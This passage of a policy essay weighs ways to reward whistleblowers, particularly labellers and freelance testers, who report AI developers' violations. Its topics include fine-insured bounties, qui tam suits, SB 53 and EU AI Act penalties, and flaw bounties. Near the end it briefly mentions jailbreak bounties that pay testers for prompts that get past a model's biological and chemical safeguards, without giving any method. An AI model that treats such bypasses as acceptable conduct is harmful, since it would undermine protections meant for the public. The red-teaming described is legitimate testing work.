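The sample is too small and unusual to estimate how often whistleblowers in general suffer retaliation. It contains only famous cases, and retaliation may have helped make them famous. It also omits people who noticed wrongdoing but kept quiet, and they could best explain which deterrents a reward would have to overcome.

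The study is even less representative of data workers. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation at fault, and about four-fifths of those employees were mid-level staff or executives. At least 90% of the whistleblowers understood the general nature and extent of the wrongdoing. A labeller who knows the project only by a nickname seldom has any of these advantages.

### Giving the informant the whole fine

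The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more radical system for criminal law, called fine-insured bounties. It would work as follows:

1. A law sets a large fine for a dangerous activity.
2. Anyone who proves that a company has broken the law receives the fine.
3. Companies at risk of a fine buy insurance, so that the money is available.
4. Insurers charge careless companies more, or refuse to cover them.

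The website Extinction Bounties proposes fine-insured bounties to deter dangerous AI research. It argues that few start-ups can keep tens of millions of dollars idle in case they are fined, so insurers would supervise them. *Compare and Contrast*, on the same site, adds that the state would no longer have to detect violations itself. *Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent*, an earlier sketch that its author called a "hare-brained scheme", imagined that Arkansas would impose a $1,000 fine on anyone who tried to advance AI.

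The idea has some appeal for contractors because the informant's employment status would not matter. If the fine for releasing a model without a required safety test were $10 million, a freelance tester who proved the violation would receive the full $10 million, and a solvent insurer could pay it at once. Under SEC-style rules, the tester would receive $1 million to $3 million.

Insurance that covers fines would remove the main safeguard against staged violations. Grunewald points out that two people who stage a violation normally lose money, because the fine is larger than the reward. With a $10 million fine and a $3 million reward, they lose $7 million between them. If an insurer pays the fine and the informant receives all of it, they gain $10 million, less the premiums.

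Insurers could refuse to cover deliberate violations, and California law already bars them from covering losses a policyholder causes wilfully. But then insurance would not cover the people the system most needs to deter. For offenders who cannot pay, *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* suggests prison, which would give the informant nothing.

An informant might also sell their silence to the company, a problem that Extinction Bounties discusses in *The Catches*. The company might offer more than the fine, because silence would also protect its reputation.

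It is uncertain how well insurers would supervise AI developers. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurers' efforts to prevent losses depend on the kind of customer and risk. Car insurers can set prices from millions of past accidents, but nobody has comparable records for dangerous AI models. An insurer could also reduce its losses by making violations harder to prove, for example by asking developers to monitor contractors more closely and impose stricter NDAs. A law on fine-insured bounties would have to forbid that.

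### Qui tam suits about AI

A qui tam law would also let private people enforce a rule, without involving insurers. Grunewald mentions qui tam suits against companies that break export controls as an alternative or addition to rewards from BIS. There seems to be no bill that would allow such suits over the safety of AI models.

California could create a reward for reports about AI by amending SB 53. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties. The state already lets employees sue over many breaches of its labour law and keep 35% of the penalties. The same share of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $350,000. A state law would avoid the main constitutional objections to the False Claims Act, which rest on clauses about federal officers and the president's powers. Those clauses do not govern suits on a state's behalf.

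The small potential payout is a bigger obstacle. Triple damages, as under the False Claims Act, would add nothing if a developer misled the public about safety without costing the government money. The suit would then be worth no more than the fixed penalty, and a large developer could spend more than $1 million on its defence. Few lawyers would take such a case for part of $350,000 unless the law also made a losing developer pay their fees.

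Contractors would again struggle to gather the detailed evidence needed to file a qui tam suit. A labeller with one suspicious message would do better to send it to an agency, which might have the power to demand the rest of the evidence. A qui tam suit would be a good option for a tester who had kept both the original test results and the company's altered version.

### Which reports a reward can buy

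A reward paid out of a fine requires a broken rule and a fine large enough to share. Officials must also be able to check the report. The reward can help prevent harm only if the informant can earn it before anyone gets hurt.

| Subject of the report | Rule | Largest fine | How officials could check | Before any harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled AI chips | Export controls | Twice the value of the deal | Shipping papers, payments and serial numbers | Yes, if someone has attempted or conspired to export them |
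| A frontier developer's false statement about catastrophic risk | SB 53 | $1 million per violation for a large developer | Compare the test records with the statement | Yes, because the statement is the violation |
| Invented labels sold to a private client | Fraud law, if the vendor knowingly deceived the client | Depends on the case | Work logs and managers' messages | Yes, once the vendor has tried to deceive the client |
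| A dangerous model that breaks no law | None | None | Repeat the tests, if officials have access | Yes, but there is no fine to share |

Chip smuggling does well on every test. Chips are physical objects, their buyers and sellers leave records, and a person with no inside knowledge can sometimes find the evidence. The research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI chip and found that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC appeared to have made it. TSMC could face a fine of more than $1 billion, and IAPS calculates that the discovery might have earned a $300 million award if the bill had been law. The bill pays only individuals, so the analysts, rather than the firm, would have had to apply.

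A false safety statement is also fairly easy to check. If a freelance tester recorded that a model gave expert help with a biological weapon and the developer published that it did not, an investigator could compare the two. SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer might say that later tests gave a different result. Messages showing that managers knew the statement was false would make the tip much stronger. The state could fine the company before anyone had used the model to cause harm.

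The warning in LawAI's biological-weapons example, where the release breaks no law, is much harder to reward. Suppose a tester believes the release carries a 5% chance of a fatal attack. The warning may have been right even if five years pass without one. An agency could not fine the developer for taking that risk unless a rule limited it, and it would be perverse to pay the tester only after an attack.

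Legislators could address part of this problem by requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities, keep the results and send the worst ones to a regulator. A reward would then pay someone who revealed a missing test or a hidden result, because either would break the rules. It would still not pay someone who reported a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

People who report such dangers need strong protection from retaliation. An agency could also pay them a fixed amount from its own budget if its experts repeated the informant's test and confirmed the danger. That would work for a fault that appears whenever someone enters the same prompt, but not for a forecast of how people will use the model. The agency would need access to the model, as well as money to pay informants when it collects no fine.

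### What the rewards would be worth

SB 53 does not pay informants. If it paid them 10 to 30% of penalties, its maximum penalty of $1 million would produce an award of $100,000 to $300,000. An SEC-style minimum would rule out even that award, because it requires a penalty of more than $1 million. If SB 53 added awards, it would be worth leaving out the minimum, as the Senate did when it dropped the minimum from the chips bill.

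The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. The maximum for developers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU does not reward informants either, but the table shows how large rewards would be at the same percentages.

The table uses the median self-reported pay of engineers at Anthropic, $557,000 a year, though a senior researcher would probably earn more. It also uses the pay of a labeller in Nairobi earning $2 an hour, the top rate for Sama's work for OpenAI, which comes to $4,160 for 52 weeks of 40 hours. The table treats one euro as one dollar for simplicity.

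| Largest fine | Reward of 10 to 30% | In the engineer's pay | In the labeller's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million | $100,000 to $300,000 | 2 to 6 months | 24 to 72 years |
| AI Act, smaller developer: €15 million | €1.5 million to €4.5 million | 3 to 8 years | 361 to 1,082 years |
| AI Act, developer with a turnover of €5 billion: €150 million | €15 million to €45 million | 27 to 81 years | 3,606 to 10,817 years |

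These are the most an informant could receive. At the SEC's 2025 success rate of about one in seven, the chance of a $300,000 reward is worth about $43,000, which is less than a month's pay for the engineer. If the engineer also has a 25% chance of losing a year's income, the expected cost is about $139,000. The 25% is only a rough guide, since it is the middle of Beri and Baker's range for unfair dismissal, but in purely financial terms the engineer would clearly be better off staying silent.

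For the labeller, the same chance of a reward is worth about ten years' pay, while a 25% chance of losing a year's income is an expected loss of $1,040. The labeller therefore has a strong financial reason to report and the engineer has little, but the labeller will seldom know whether a developer has lied about catastrophic risk, while the engineer is more likely to know.

A higher percentage would not solve this, because even the whole $1 million would be less than two years' pay for the engineer. Beri and Baker repeat a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Meta offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Only the largest European fines or chip cases could produce a comparable reward. Most of the whistleblowers in the study had moral reasons to come forward, so a reward does not have to match everything an engineer could lose. But for rewards to influence senior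 staff, California would need penalties that rise with a developer's revenue.

Large rewards also encourage weak tips from people on low pay. A report with a 1% chance of earning $300,000 is worth $3,000 on average, or almost nine months of the labeller's income, and takes little effort to send. If thousands of workers made that calculation, the agency would have trouble finding the good reports. A small fixed payment for useful evidence, with a larger award only for decisive evidence, would pay honest workers sooner and reduce the incentive to send weak tips.

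### Problems with tips from contracted workers

Contracted workers usually know only part of what happened. One labeller may have seen the instruction to fake a dataset, another may have the invoice, and a tester may have noticed the bad results. The chips bill lets people report jointly, which would help them combine such evidence. This would work reasonably well for workers who know one another, but strangers on a labelling platform would have trouble finding partners and might break an NDA by looking for them. A list of project nicknames would also let an agency link separate reports.

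Under the chips bill, people who report together receive equal shares of the award. If 200 labellers reported the same instruction and were awarded $300,000, each would get $1,500, or a little over four months' pay in Nairobi. That could be enough to make reporting worthwhile, and 200 people are harder to punish quietly than one. But if someone with a complete file reported jointly with nine people who had each seen a single message, the person with the file would receive $30,000 instead of the $300,000 for reporting alone.

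Dividing an award according to what each person contributed would be better than paying only the first informant. Paying only the first would be simpler, but it would encourage workers to send poor evidence quickly and give later witnesses no financial reason to cooperate. If the agency divided awards, it could still encourage early reports by guaranteeing the first useful informant a minimum share. Deciding each person's share would take staff time and lead to disputes.

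Data vendors might use a reward programme to attack their competitors. A vendor's managers know how the work should look and may recognise a rival's impossible prices or faked labels, but they also gain if the rival loses its client. The chips bill pays only individuals, but a manager could still file in their own name or ask a friend to file. Requiring informants to declare any commercial interest would help investigators judge tips from honest people, though dishonest informants could hide theirs.

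Agencies should still accept tips from competitors, because an accurate report is useful whatever its motive. The greater danger is that a client hears of an unproven accusation and cancels the contract, which would put innocent workers out of a job. Keeping the investigation secret until officials have found independent evidence would prevent much of that harm, unless the competitor also told the client.

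Fabricated evidence is a more difficult problem, since anyone can now use AI to produce convincing messages and test logs. The chips bill requires informants to submit their information under penalty of perjury to qualify for an award. Those who knowingly lie lose the bill's protection from retaliation, and BIS can ban people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible. These rules should deter an engineer in California, but they would do less to deter someone abroad who uses a false name, because American prosecutors might never find or extradite that person.

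The best defence against forged evidence is to pay only when officials have confirmed it from another source. They could obtain the original messages from the company or platform, check their creation dates and question other people who received them. This should catch most forgeries if the agency acts before the company deletes its records. Some honest informants would still get nothing because a company had destroyed the proof, so the law would need heavy penalties for destroying it.

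An informant can also create a real violation in order to report it. Grunewald thinks it very unlikely that anyone would trick an employer into breaking export rules to claim a reward, and knows of no such case in other programmes. Creating a violation would be easier on a labelling platform, where a freelancer could paste in a chatbot's answers, persuade friends to do the same and then report the platform for selling them. To prevent this, a law could limit rewards to evidence that managers knew about the fraud or deliberately ignored it.

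A reward law would do better to exclude only the people who planned the wrongdoing and reduce awards for those who followed instructions. Refusing to pay anyone who took part would lose too many useful witnesses. Between 20 and 33% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were complicit. Labellers who invented answers on a supervisor's orders may be the only people who can prove the orders existed.

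Rewards may also encourage people to take more secret material than they need. A freelance tester who works for several developers could copy confidential prompts, test results or instructions for misusing a model. The chips bill would generally bar payment for information obtained through a crime, but its exceptions are so broad that, read literally, they would let BIS pay a person who hacked into a company's files, told a supervisor and waited 120 days. IAPS suggests that the exceptions should probably not apply to information obtained by crime.

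An AI reward programme should tell informants to describe where the evidence is and let investigators collect it. Officials could then obtain dangerous technical details through a secure channel, so informants would not have to carry them on personal laptops. This works well if the agency has the power to demand documents and enough experts to understand them. Otherwise, informants will feel they must copy everything to be believed.

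The agency must also protect the informant's identity. The chips bill bars Commerce Department staff from revealing it in most circumstances but allows them to share information with foreign law enforcement under whatever promises of confidentiality the Secretary considers appropriate. That could endanger a reseller's employee if the reseller has friends in the local police. A safer rule would require American officials to get the informant's consent before giving a foreign government any identifying information.

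### Payments for finding flaws

Some AI developers already pay outsiders for a different kind of information through bug bounties, in which a company invites people to look for faults in its product and pays for the ones it considers important. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first tester who found a single prompt that made GPT-5 answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Testers had to apply and sign an NDA.

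Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes several ways to run schemes that pay for reports about AI. A developer's expert panel could judge each discovery against broad criteria, or bounty hunters could propose subjects to investigate and be promised payment for certain results. An independent body could give hunters access to several companies' models in one place. Developers could also let a small group of trusted hunters test private systems and learn more about how those systems were trained.

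Flaw bounties can pay for reports of dangers that break no law, whereas a share of a fine is available only when there is a violation. If a tester shows that a model will explain how to make a pathogen, the developer can pay the tester the same day and fix the flaw before release. Freelancers can also do this as ordinary paid work, without accusing a client of wrongdoing.

Under a flaw bounty, however, the developer decides what counts as a flaw, and it has no reason to pay for evidence of its own misconduct. Suppose a tester wins $25,000 for finding a way round a model's safeguards. The developer announces that it has fixed the fault, but the tester finds that the same prompt still works. If the developer knew this, it has made a false safety statement, and the bounty would pay the tester nothing for reporting it to the attorney general. The developer might also claim that the report broke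 the NDA and refuse to invite the tester again. Developers that run flaw bounties should therefore exempt reports to public authorities from the NDA and promise not to exclude anyone for making one.
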